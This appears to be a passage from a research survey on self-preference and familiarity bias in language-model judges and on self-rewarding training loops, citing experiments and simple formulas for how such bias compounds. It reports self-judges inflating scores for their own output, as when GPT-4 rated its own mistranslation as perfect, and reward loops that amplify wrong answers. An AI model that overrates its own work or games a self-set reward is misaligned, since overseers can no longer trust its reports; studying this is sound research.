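| Test set | No training | Judge: frozen copy of the policy | Judge: Qwen2.5-7B | Judge: Llama-3.1-8B | Judge: Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 32.2 | 44.5 | 45.3 | 43.7 | 45.9 |
| RaR-Medicine | 27.7 | 35.5 | 36.6 | 34.5 | 36.3 |
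| ResearchQA | 41.2 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 56.8 | 55.4 |
| RaR-Science | 36.2 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 43.6 | 43.5 |

The self-judged policy scored higher than the Llama-judged one on both medical sets and lower on the other two. It trailed the alternatives by at most 1.8 points, on ResearchQA, where training had added almost 14 points.

The larger judges were presumably also more capable, so the experiment does not separate the effects of bias and ability. A tiny model's weaker judgement and any harmful preference for its own text should both have lowered the self-judged scores, but together they lowered them very little, unless self-judging has some advantage that offset the loss. The outside grader belongs to the same family as the policy, and differences of a point or so could easily be chance.

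The written criteria may matter a good deal here, because a judge that checks whether an answer tells the patient to call an ambulance has less room for taste than one that rates "quality" from 1 to 10. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Ant Group, used the same kind of criteria in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 of the easier HealthBench conversations, whose criteria reflect physicians' judgement, and tested it on the 1,000 hardest.

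GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, graded the test. Qwen3-32B scored 0.147 before training and 0.446 after training with a frozen copy of itself as grader. When the current policy did the grading, and so changed during training, the score reached 0.486 in one run and 0.500 in another. The closer match between author and grader did not visibly hurt the score in these runs, though whether that would hold over many rounds is a separate question. The answers did grow longer and become less clear and concise.

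The same paper shows that a model's high scores for its own answers are not enough to establish self-enhancement. Before training, Qwen3-32B gave its own test answers 0.288, almost twice the 0.147 that GPT-4.1 gave them. Kimi K2, which comes from another developer and had not written the answers, gave them 0.250. Most of the excess over GPT-4.1's score was therefore leniency that Qwen shared with Kimi, which Ye and colleagues attribute to weaker graders making more mistakes.

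None of these experiments measured how strongly the judge favoured its own text, and the judge may not have favoured it at all. Haiku may even have underrated its own responses. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found a positive bias in 8 of 20 models and a negative one in 9, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative bias.

None of these experiments varied the strength of the bias while holding the judge's ability fixed, which would be necessary to isolate the bias's effect. Adding a fixed number of points to every grade would be easy but would reveal little, because the added points cancel when responses from the same model are compared. A more informative experiment would give the judge a preference that some of the policy's responses can satisfy better than others.

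## Preference for familiar text, which survives same-model comparison

Two responses from the same model can differ in how familiar they are to the judge, so a judge that prefers familiar text can pass that preference on to the policy. The main evidence that judges have this preference comes from *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Koki Wataoka, Tsubasa Takahashi and Ryokan Ri of SB Intuitions. Wataoka also co-wrote the 2023 paper by Saito and colleagues that argued self-enhancement bias matters little in training.

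### Eight judges on Chatbot Arena

Wataoka and colleagues used the Chatbot Arena dataset of 33,000 conversations. Each conversation has a user's question, answers from two different models, and a person's verdict on which was better. The judges were eight models whose answers appear in the dataset: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and six early open models. The researchers gave each judge every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities it assigned to "A" and "B".

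The measure of bias comes from equal opportunity, a fairness standard for classifiers. A hiring filter meets this standard if it accepts the same share of good candidates from every group. Here, the two groups are the pairs in which people preferred the judge's own answer and the pairs in which they preferred the other answer. The bias is the judge's rate of agreement with people in the first group minus its rate in the second.

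People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 94.5% of them. They preferred the other answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in about 42%. The difference between these rates gives GPT-4 a bias score of 0.52, the highest of the eight judges. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also had a clear bias. The other five scored fairly close to zero, three of them below zero.

In one case where GPT-4 disagreed with people, a user had asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it could not see physical objects and then gave a list, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Both answers were good, so the choice depended on style.

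The figure of 0.52 probably overstates GPT-4's favouritism, because GPT-4 won so often. Suppose a judge's own answer is truly better in 90% of pairs, and that people and the judge each identify the better answer 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. The judge will agree with people in 89% of the pairs where they preferred its answer, but in only 50% of the pairs where they preferred the rival's, since half of those votes are human mistakes. Its measured bias is the difference, 0.39, even though it has no favouritism. For a judge whose answers usually lose, the same effect produces a negative score.

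*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises the related problem that judges are often simply unsure about hard questions. It therefore compares a judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for wrong answers from a similarly capable model.

### Equal perplexity, different authors

To look for a cause, Wataoka and colleagues calculated each answer's perplexity under each judge model. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then counted how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer in each group. They left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because they could not obtain perplexities for them.

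Four of the other six judges (the two Vicuna models, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia-12b) favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. The exceptions were dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b. At a given difference in perplexity, the four judges chose their own answer about as often as they chose another model's answer in pairs that did not include their own.

All six models also assigned lower perplexity, on average, to their own answers than to other models' answers. A judge that scores familiar text higher will therefore tend to favour its own answers, even if authorship has no effect on its scores.

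The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it first appears. Of the four judges that fit the pattern, only Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B had a clear self-enhancement bias, and GPT-4, the most biased judge, is not among them. In a follow-up, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did. But the dataset has no human votes on those models' answers, so the follow-up could not compare how they judged their own text with how they judged other models' text. The study does support a preference for familiar text in a fairly wide range of judges. That preference is what matters for training on same-model comparisons, whether or not it fully explains self-enhancement bias.

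### Why subtraction does not remove it

The earlier formula for a judge's score needs one more term. When the judge wrote both responses, each receives

s = q + b + c × log p_judge

Here q is quality and b is the authorship bonus, as before. The new term contains the log-probability that the judge gives the whole response, and c measures how strongly the judge rewards familiarity. The gap between two responses is then

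s1 − s2 = (q1 − q2) + c × (log p_judge of response 1 − log p_judge of response 2)

The authorship bonus cancels, but the familiarity term remains unless the judge finds both responses equally probable.

Suppose a model writes two equally good answers of 100 tokens each. The judge gives the tokens an average log-probability of −0.5 in the first and −0.6 in the second, so the totals are −50 and −60. If c is 0.05, the first answer scores 0.5 higher, and the judge prefers it 62% of the time. The better response had the same advantage in the earlier example of the authorship bonus.

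A reward model fitted to such labels can learn the preference, because familiarity varies within pairs. GRPO does not remove it either, because subtracting the group's average reward removes only the effect of the group's average familiarity, and the more familiar responses still get higher rewards.

### One round of training

As before, the best policy is proportional to p_ref × e^(reward/β), where p_ref is the starting model's probability for a response. If the reward is q + c × log p_judge, the second factor splits in two:

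e^((q + c × log p_judge)/β) = e^(q/β) × p_judge^(c/β)

The optimal policy is therefore proportional to

p_ref × e^(q/β) × p_judge^(c/β)

If the judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, p_judge equals p_ref, and the two powers combine into p_ref^(1 + c/β). This causes sharpening, where training makes responses that were already likely even more likely, beyond what their quality justifies.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user asks for a name for a black cat, and the starting model answers "Shadow" 60% of the time and "Inky" 40% of the time. The two names are equally good. With c = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.5. Raising 0.6 and 0.4 to that power gives about 0.465 and 0.253, which rescale to 65% and 35%. An authorship bonus of any size would have left the split at 60% and 40%.

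A reward error of only 0.05 × log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.02, in Shadow's favor is enough to cause this shift. The shift grows as the penalty for drifting weakens, from about 61% Shadow with β = 0.5 to about 80% with β = 0.02. The penalty does not specifically discourage sharpening, because the sharpened policy still prefers the same answers as the starting model. In the 65/35 case, the KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.005, compared with 0.51 for a policy that always answers Shadow.

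If a judge from another family assigns Inky four times the probability of Shadow, the same values of c and β produce a policy that answers Shadow 43% of the time and Inky 57%. The policy wrote both answers, but training has moved it towards the one the judge finds more probable. Switching judges therefore changes which text the policy learns to prefer, but doesn't remove the preference for familiar text.

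These figures are for a single round with a fixed judge. If the trained policy then judges the next round, the effect can accumulate.

### Sharpening in published theory

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) studies a simpler case in which the reward is the model's own log-probability for a response. In the notation above, q is zero and c is 1, so the exponent is 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 11, and a 60/40 split becomes about 99/1. As β approaches zero, the probability that the policy gives the most likely response approaches 1.

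One training method draws both responses in each pair from the same base model and trains on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. The training signal therefore depends only on how familiar each response is.

Huang and colleagues present sharpening as a way for models to improve, because a model may assign a good answer a high probability without reliably producing it. They tested this by drawing 50 responses to each question and keeping the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this was often more accurate than the usual shortcut of taking the most likely token at each step.

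Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, derive the same exponent as the cat example, 1 + c/β, but apply it to human preferences. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who wrote *Grad2Reward*.) They argue that people also overrate conventional text, and that training on these preferences makes models repetitive. When many answers are equally good, a preference for the typical one acts as a tiebreaker. In one of their examples, a model asked to name a US state kept giving answers such as California and Texas.

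They estimated the strength of this preference from 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had marked as equally correct. They measured how typical each response was with two base models, which gave coefficients of 0.57 and 0.65. When typicality differed by one standard deviation, the more typical response had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful.

These coefficients can't go directly into the exponent, because they apply to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. For a 100-token response, a coefficient of 0.57 corresponds to c = 0.0057. With β = 0.1, the exponent is about 1.06, not the 6.7 that direct substitution would give. The cat example's value of 0.05 would match these raters only for responses of about 11 tokens.

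Even an exponent of 1.06 can matter for longer text, because total log-probabilities differ more. For the two 100-token answers above, whose totals differ by 10, it would multiply the odds of the more familiar answer by about 1.8. The total also falls with each added token, so a reward based on it favours short responses. Perplexity averages over tokens, so it doesn't have this built-in bias.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) identifies a separate way that training preserves a model's existing preferences. In a simple case with two responses, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the starting model's probabilities times the reward model's preferences. If the reward model has no preference between Shadow and Inky, the penalty for drifting from the starting model preserves its 60/40 split. If the reward model also prefers Shadow 60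 to 40, merely because it is familiar, that preference shifts the split to 69/31.

### When familiar text is also better text

Familiar text is often better text, a link the analysis so far has left out. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, the small model Phi-3.5-Mini gave noticeably higher probabilities to its correct answers on competition mathematics problems than to its incorrect ones. A judge that preferred the more probable answer would often be right, and sharpening would raise the policy's accuracy.

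If low-perplexity answers were simply better, people should prefer them too, so Wataoka and colleagues compare judges with people and count as bias only the amount by which the judges' preference is stronger. But their study is correlational. They did not rewrite answers to make them more or less familiar while holding quality fixed, so the judges could have been responding to some other property that goes with low perplexity.

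Comparing a judge with human votes may also miss part of the bias. If Zhang and colleagues are right that people overrate typical text, a judge that overrates it to the same degree will look unbiased. The same paper examines UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. Under various open base models, the response GPT-4 preferred was the more probable one in roughly 58% to 60% of pairs. Rates in the human-labelled datasets were similar or somewhat lower. These figures do not control for quality or use GPT-4's own probabilities.

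A response's probability sometimes clearly fails to match its quality. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a question that both helium and oganesson answer correctly. A model is much more likely to write helium because the word is more common, but a good judge should accept both. The paper also reports that some incorrect answers had much higher probabilities than correct ones, partly because they were short, generic and close to the wording of the prompt.

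*Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) provides evidence that judges make this kind of mistake. On two tasks, describing data in words and correcting grammar, judges gave more probable text higher scores than people did. A method for reducing this bias improved the judges' evaluations in many cases. If probability had been only a sign of quality, reducing its influence should have made the judges worse.

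Some preference for familiar text may therefore help training on problems with one right answer. But on open-ended tasks, where many responses are good, it is more likely to make the policy's responses less varied without making them better.

### Later tests of familiarity and authorship

Several studies from 2026 provide evidence on whether judges respond to familiarity or to authorship. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models each wrote descriptions of products, academic papers and films, and the same five models then chose between those descriptions and human-written ones.

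The models strongly preferred model-written text, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. But the models showed no detectable extra preference for their own text. The pooled estimate was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so a small effect remains possible. The result fits the idea that judges favour a familiar style whoever wrote it, but the analysis did not measure perplexity, and the models may have shared a preference for something other than familiarity.

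Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten recent models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made them. Each model still had recognisable habits in what it chose. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with one time in ten by guessing.

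Across all ten judges, the apparent preference for their own selections was 0.18 points after adjusting for selection quality and judge strictness. It fell to 0.003 when the researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. One would expect this if self-enhancement bias depends largely on how text is written.

In a second experiment, the researchers told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Judges gave scores about 0.4 points higher under the first label, whether or not it was true. Familiarity can't explain this difference, because the selections were the same under both labels. In ordinary training on same-model comparisons, though, the judge usually sees no labels. If it did, a truthful label would be the same for both responses, so its effect should mostly cancel.

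The main evidence against familiarity as the whole explanation comes from *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). The paper measured how often judges passed a response on a specific criterion it had failed. It then divided the rate for a judge's own responses by the rate for unrelated models' responses, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

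For nine open models, they repeated this calculation within groups of responses that had similar perplexity for the judge. In the most familiar quarter of responses, the ratio was still 1.48 on coding problems, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.61. It was 1.03 on medical conversations and 0.94 on instruction-following tasks. The less familiar groups contained too few of the judges' own responses for reliable figures.

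At least on the coding problems, judges seem to favour their own responses for some reason besides familiarity. The control is fairly coarse, because a judge's own responses may still be the most familiar ones within that quarter. Pombal and colleagues also found that favouritism was stronger when a judge recognised a response as its own, which suggests self-recognition as an alternative cause. If a judge recognises only one of two responses from the same model, even a bonus for authorship may not cancel out.

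Familiarity is also only one of many influences on judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared judges' preferences with differences in log-perplexity for answers in different languages. The correlation was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. The judge still favoured English over Chinese answers when the difference in perplexity was the same.

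None of these studies measured how strongly a judge prefers the more familiar of two equally good responses from the same model. *RankAlign* (2025) comes close by comparing, across a range of candidate answers, how likely a model is to produce an answer with how likely the same model is to call it correct. But a strong correlation between the two could mean either that the model favours familiar answers or that it is good at both producing and recognising correct ones.

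A more direct test would sample many responses from one model to problems with checkable answers, keep pairs of correct responses that are about equally long and clear, and ask the judge to choose between them. The rate at which the judge's preference rises with the difference in log-probability would estimate c. Repeating the test with judges from other families would help show whether each judge favours text that is familiar to it in particular or they all favour the same conventional writing.

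## What happens when a model rewards itself over many rounds

A policy that has trained on its own judgements can judge its new responses and train again. If it makes the same mistake in each round of judging, the mistake can build up. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University ran an influential early version of this loop in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They hoped the judge would improve along with the policy, whereas an ordinary reward model stays fixed. They used Llama 2 70B, which is now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

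### Two rounds of self-reward

The first model in the series, M1, trained on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and on 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. A model wrote the grades in those examples, but the researchers kept only grades that ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

A separate, fixed model then generated new prompts. M1 wrote four responses to each prompt and graded each response three times on a scale from 0 to 5, with points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The researchers averaged the three grades and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, dropping the pair if the two tied. DPO on 3,964 of these pairs produced M2. M2 wrote and graded responses in the same way, and DPO on 6,942 of the resulting pairs produced M3. The same model wrote both responses in each pair, so any fixed bonus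 it gave its own writing would have cancelled in both rounds, except where a grade reached the maximum of 5.

GPT-4 compared the models' responses to 256 test prompts. M2 beat M1 in 55.5% of cases and lost in 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 in 47.7% and lost in 12.5%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the win rate rose from 9.9% for M1 to 15.4% for M2 and 20.4% for M3. The researchers also rated responses to 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written which, and saw the same trend. This human check was small, and the raters had designed the method.

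The average length of responses on AlpacaEval also grew, from 1,092 for M1 to 1,552 for M2 and 2,552 for M3, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the gain. Mathematics and reasoning improved least. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 60.3% for M1 to 57.7% for M3.

The judge seemed to get slightly better at ranking answers written by people. M1 agreed with human rankings on 78.7% of pairs, M2 on 80.4% and M3 on 81.7%. The test didn't include answers written by the models, so M3 could still have become a worse judge of its own writing.

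### More rounds, and no human examples

The later paper *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extended the loop to four rounds, using a version of Yuan and colleagues' method with a control on length. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after each round was 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%, while the average length stayed close to 2,000 characters. So the win rate can rise without responses getting steadily longer, but the gains had almost stopped by the fourth round.

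In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a version of Llama-3-8B that graded itself got worse in the third round, when its length-corrected score on the same benchmark fell from 21.8% to 16.9%. The paper's own method, which calculates rewards from the policy's probabilities instead of asking for grades, also did worse in that round. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts in every round may be the cause. It did not measure whether the judge's bias had grown.

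In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied Yuan and colleagues' self-reward method to Qwen3-8B without the human examples that the method normally starts from. Training did not improve the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which was 52.4% before and 51.3% afterwards.

Coarse grades may explain this as well as bias does. *IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested Yuan and colleagues' five-point grading on pairs of responses where one was known to be better. Llama-3-8B-Instruct graded the better response higher in only 32% of pairs, partly because models often gave both responses the same grade. When the researchers instead asked the same model whether each response was acceptable and compared its probabilities of answering "Yes", it was right in 69% of pairs.

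In Ou and colleagues' own method, the model writes four responses and compares them in pairs instead of grading them. It compares each pair several times, swapping the order in half the comparisons, and each response earns a reward based on how often it wins. The model also earns a reward as judge whenever a verdict agrees with the overall ranking. The win rate rose to 59.9% with this method.

The judge is rewarded for being consistent, whether or not it is accurate. A judge that always chose the more familiar response would be perfectly consistent and earn the full reward. The improvement on AlpacaEval suggests the judge's preferences were useful on the whole, but training lasted only a few dozen steps, too few to show what a longer run would produce.

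### Frozen and updated judges

A developer can keep the original judge for every round or replace it with the newly trained policy. The example of the black cat's name shows how much this can matter. The policy again starts at 60% "Shadow" and 40% "Inky", two equally good names, and the exponent in the first round is again 1.5. These are invented numbers, and they assume that training reaches the exact solution each time:

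| Round | Frozen judge | Judge updated each round | Updated judge, penalty tied to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% Shadow | 60% Shadow | 60% Shadow |
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| 3 | 73% | 80% | 68% |

The first two versions penalize drift from the previous round's policy. The frozen judge always assigns Shadow 1.5 times the probability of Inky, so each round multiplies the odds by the same factor, about 1.22. The updated judge assigns Shadow a higher relative probability after each round, so the factor grows. After three rounds, the original odds are raised to the power 2.5 with the frozen judge and 1.5³, or about 3.4, with the updated one. After ten rounds, Shadow's probability would be 92% with the frozen judge and almost 100% with the updated one.

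In the last column, the penalty is always measured from the original model. The exponent rises from 1.5 to 1.75 to 1.875 and never passes 2, so Shadow never exceeds 69%. The exponent stays bounded only because the preference is weak relative to the penalty. In the earlier notation, c/β is 0.5, and the exponent levels off at 1/(1 − c/β). If c/β were 1 or more, it would keep growing without limit. With a frozen judge and the penalty still measured from the original model, further rounds would change nothing, and Shadow would stay at 65%.

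*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme version of the updated judge. The reward for a response is the model's own log-probability, as in Huang and colleagues' study of sharpening, but here it is recalculated every round under the current policy.

An updated judge reinforces whichever answer gains ground in the first round, so it speeds up good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose β = 0.1 and Inky is better by 0.03, which outweighs the judge's initial preference of about 0.02 for Shadow. After three rounds, Shadow falls to 53% with the frozen judge and 49% with the updated one. If Inky is better by only 0.01, Shadow rises instead, to 67% with the frozen judge and 71% with the updated one.

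Updating the judge can also make it more skilled, and keeps its training relevant to the text it reads. In the HealthBench experiments with Qwen3-32B, an updated grader produced better results than a frozen one. The danger is greatest when the judge's errors follow the policy's own probabilities.

### When the most common answer earns the reward

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which the errors do follow the policy's probabilities. In the methods it examines most closely, the policy answers the same question many times, and the reward depends on how well those answers agree. Under the hard rule, a response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. Under the soft rule, the reward is the share of responses that gave the same final answer. Each update to the policy therefore also changes the source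 of the reward.

The researchers chose mostly mathematics problems, where an answer key gives the correct reward for every response. This let them define two measures:

reward noise = average of |reward given − correct reward|

self-feedback bias = 1 − average of |reward given − reward from the policy's own votes|

Reward noise is 0 if every reward is correct. Self-feedback bias is 1 if the rewards repeat the policy's own votes, and it falls as another source of information changes the rewards. Despite its name, this bias does not depend on who wrote the responses.

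Suppose a policy answers a question 16 times. Ten responses say 42, which is wrong, four say 36, which is right, and two say 40. Under the hard rule, the responses that say 42 earn 1 and those that say 36 earn 0, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong and the noise is 0.875. Under the soft rule, 42 earns 0.625, 36 earns 0.25 and 40 earns 0.125, and the noise is about 0.59. If 42 had been the right answer, the hard rule would have made no errors.

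Training then makes 42 more common. If it appears in 14 of the next 16 responses, all 14 receive an undeserved reward. Tan and colleagues saw this pattern in their runs. Reward noise accumulated over training, a growing share of it came from rewarding wrong answers, and accuracy stopped improving.

They also tested how much these undeserved rewards matter. They trained a policy on arithmetic problems with the hard rule and used the answer key to correct some of the rewards as training went on:

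| Correction | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of undeserved rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of undeserved rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of undeserved rewards | 83.1% |
| All undeserved rewards | 96.0% |
| All missing rewards for right answers | 74.8% |

Most of the errors were undeserved rewards, so correcting all of those also meant correcting more errors than correcting all the missed rewards. But in a separate experiment with artificial errors, the researchers held the total amount of noise fixed, and rewarding wrong answers still did more damage than failing to reward right ones. They also found that tying rewards more closely to the policy's votes helped when the most common answer was right and hurt when it was wrong, much as an updated judge does in the cat example.

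### Pooling the votes of several policies

Tan and colleagues trained several copies of the policy on different parts of the data and pooled their votes to weaken the loop. Suppose one copy gives the answer 42 five times and 36 three times, while another gives 42 twice and 36 six times. The first copy alone would reward 42, but the pooled vote favors 36 by nine to seven.

The full method moves from the soft rule towards the hard one as the pool becomes more confident, and it trains on fewer responses with the most common answer when agreement is weak. When the most common answer was wrong, selecting responses this way reduced the reward noise from 65.5% to 50.5%. After training, the researchers merged the copies into a single model.

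Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on six sets of competition problems:

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| Most common answer (hard rule) | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Share of votes (soft rule) | 27.1% | 31.6% |
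| Policy's own confidence | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Pooled votes of two copies | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Policy as written judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |

Pooling achieved most of the gain that came from using the answer key. It used the same total number of responses per question as the other methods, but holding two copies took about twice the memory.

The right-hand column shows that self-reward can raise a model's average accuracy even as the model stops finding right answers to many problems it could previously solve. On the arithmetic problems, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct originally had an average accuracy of 41.5% and solved 89.2% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. After training with the hard rule, its average accuracy rose to 57.4%, but the share solved at least once fell to 60.2%. The two figures are now almost equal because the trained model gives nearly the same answer to a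 problem every time.

Pooling four copies raised average accuracy on these problems to 67.6% without the refinements and 71.5% with them. The share of problems solved at least once was 75.8%, still well below its starting level.

A vote among the copies can correct a mistake only if some of them don't make it, and all of them started from the same model. In the main experiment, the answer chosen by vote was at first only 0.5 percentage points more accurate than the average copy's answer. This advantage grew to 4.9 points partway through training, then shrank to 2.1 by the end.

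### How far this applies to written judgements

When responses are chosen by vote, no model reads them or explains which is better, so a wrong answer wins if it is common enough. A model that writes a judgement can reject a common answer if it notices the error. We therefore cannot use the figures for voting to predict how fast a judge's self-enhancement bias would grow, or whether it would grow at all.

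The soft rule rewards an answer for being probable under the current policy, and a judge that favors familiar text partly does the same. The main difference is that the soft rule adds up the probabilities of all the ways of reaching an answer, while familiarity depends on the exact wording. So a plainly worded response can be familiar even if its conclusion is unusual.

Tan and colleagues found mixed results for written self-judgement. The rewards followed the policy's votes less closely overall, but could still follow them closely on wrong responses. Self-judgement halved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the table shows, and lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics from 13.5% to 10.9%. But it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic from 41.5% to 48.3%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 48.7% to 52.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge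 and reasoning.

The worst of these results may be due more to a lack of judging skill than to favouritism. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is specialised in mathematics, and Garg and colleagues found that such models were worse than general models at recognising good responses, possibly because their training emphasises long solutions over following instructions.

### Ten rounds of rewriting

Written self-judgements do become more inflated in a related procedure called self-refinement. A model writes a response, criticises it, and uses the criticism to rewrite it. It keeps the new version only if it gives that version a higher score. The model's parameters never change, so this isn't training, but the same model writes and judges at every step.

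In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran this procedure for up to ten rounds with six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The tasks were translating four less widely used languages into English, writing a text that includes about 30 given concepts, and solving mathematics problems. They defined bias as the model's average score for its own output minus the output's true quality. For translations, the scale ran from −25 to 0, and a program usually estimated true quality by comparing each translation with a human one.

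One person also scored 50 translations from Yoruba at the start and after ten rounds. Measured against those scores, GPT-4's bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations had not measurably improved.

In one example, the original sentence was about mice that no longer had diabetes. GPT-4 translated it to mean the opposite, that animals without diabetes had developed it. Over two rewrites, GPT-4 changed the opening words from "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", but left the main error in place. The score it gave its own translation rose from −11 to −10 and then to a perfect 0. Human scores for the same three versions were −11, −12 and −11.

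Other measurements suggest the rewriting did improve style. An automatic measure of fluency and clarity rose over the rounds for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The researchers also had these three models paraphrase translations by a separate system. GPT-4 and Gemini had scored the original translations too low. Paraphrasing reduced the quality, but all three models scored the paraphrased versions more generously relative to their quality than they had scored the originals. A preference for familiar wording would produce this pattern.

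However, selection could account for part of the growth in bias. Suppose a judge has no bias on average, but scores each draft either 1 point too high or 1 point too low at random. If it chooses the higher-scoring of two equally good drafts, it overrates its choice by half a point on average, because at least one score is too high three times out of four. Keeping a rewrite only when its score goes up has a similar effect.

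The paper also tested the selection step in self-rewarding training. Three open models each wrote between 1 and 32 translations of a sentence and picked the one they scored highest. For Llama 2 7B, the bias in the chosen translation rose from 8.8 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. This shows that a high self-awarded score becomes less trustworthy as the number of candidates grows, but not that the judge itself became more biased. The researchers did not train the models on the chosen translations.

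Translation quality improved over five rounds, and the bias was lower, when the feedback came from outside the model. A separate system with access to a correct translation pointed out the location, type and severity of each error. In the diabetes example, the human score went from −11 to −2 and then −1, so GPT-4 could fix the mistake once the other system had identified it. But this feedback was unusually strong, since few real requests come with a correct answer to check against.

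Larger models were also less affected. The bias of Llama 2 7B and 13B kept growing in the later rounds, but the 70B version's bias levelled off after the fifth.

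## How strongly judges favour their own text over other models' text, and what reduces it

Most measurements of self-enhancement bias have a judge compare its own response with another model's, because any bonus it gives its own text would cancel out if it had written both. The results range from a very large bias to none, largely because researchers disagree about how an unbiased judge would have voted.

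### Recognition and preference

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised 2,000 news articles, writing one sentence for each article from the XSUM dataset and three or four short highlights for each from CNN/DailyMail. Both datasets also include human-written summaries.

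Each model then read its own summary next to one from another model or a person, with no names attached. In one prompt the researchers asked which summary it preferred, and in a separate prompt they asked which it had written. They recorded the probability the model gave to its own summary and averaged over both orders. A score of 0.5 means no preference, or no recognition:

| Score | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B |
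|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, XSUM | 0.672 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Preference for own, XSUM | 0.705 | 0.582 | 0.511 |
| Recognition, CNN | 0.747 | 0.481 | 0.505 |
| Preference for own, CNN | 0.912 | 0.431 | 0.505 |

Only GPT-4 clearly recognised and preferred its own summaries. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 often chose a summary by its position. When the researchers swapped the order of the summaries, Llama 2 reversed its preference 89% of the time and GPT-3.5 58% of the time, compared with 25% for GPT-4. Averaging the two orders pulls the scores for these reversed preferences towards 0.5, so the averages give little evidence about whether Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own summaries.

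GPT-4's summaries were also somewhat better. Twenty people with humanities degrees preferred them to GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and to Llama 2's in 63%. GPT-4 favoured its own summaries more strongly than these raters did, especially on CNN. The comparison is rough because GPT-4's scores also cover comparisons with human-written summaries, which it favoured least and the raters did not assess.

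A second argument doesn't rely on human raters. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average score of 0.7 against GPT-3.5's. If GPT-3.5 judged the same pairs by the same standard, it would give its own summaries 0.3. If it gives them 0.5 instead, the two scores add up to 1.2, and at least one judge must be favouring its own work. Panickssery and colleagues found that the scores of such pairs of judges added up to more than 1. This shows some favouritism, but not which judge is responsible.

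### Training a judge to recognise itself

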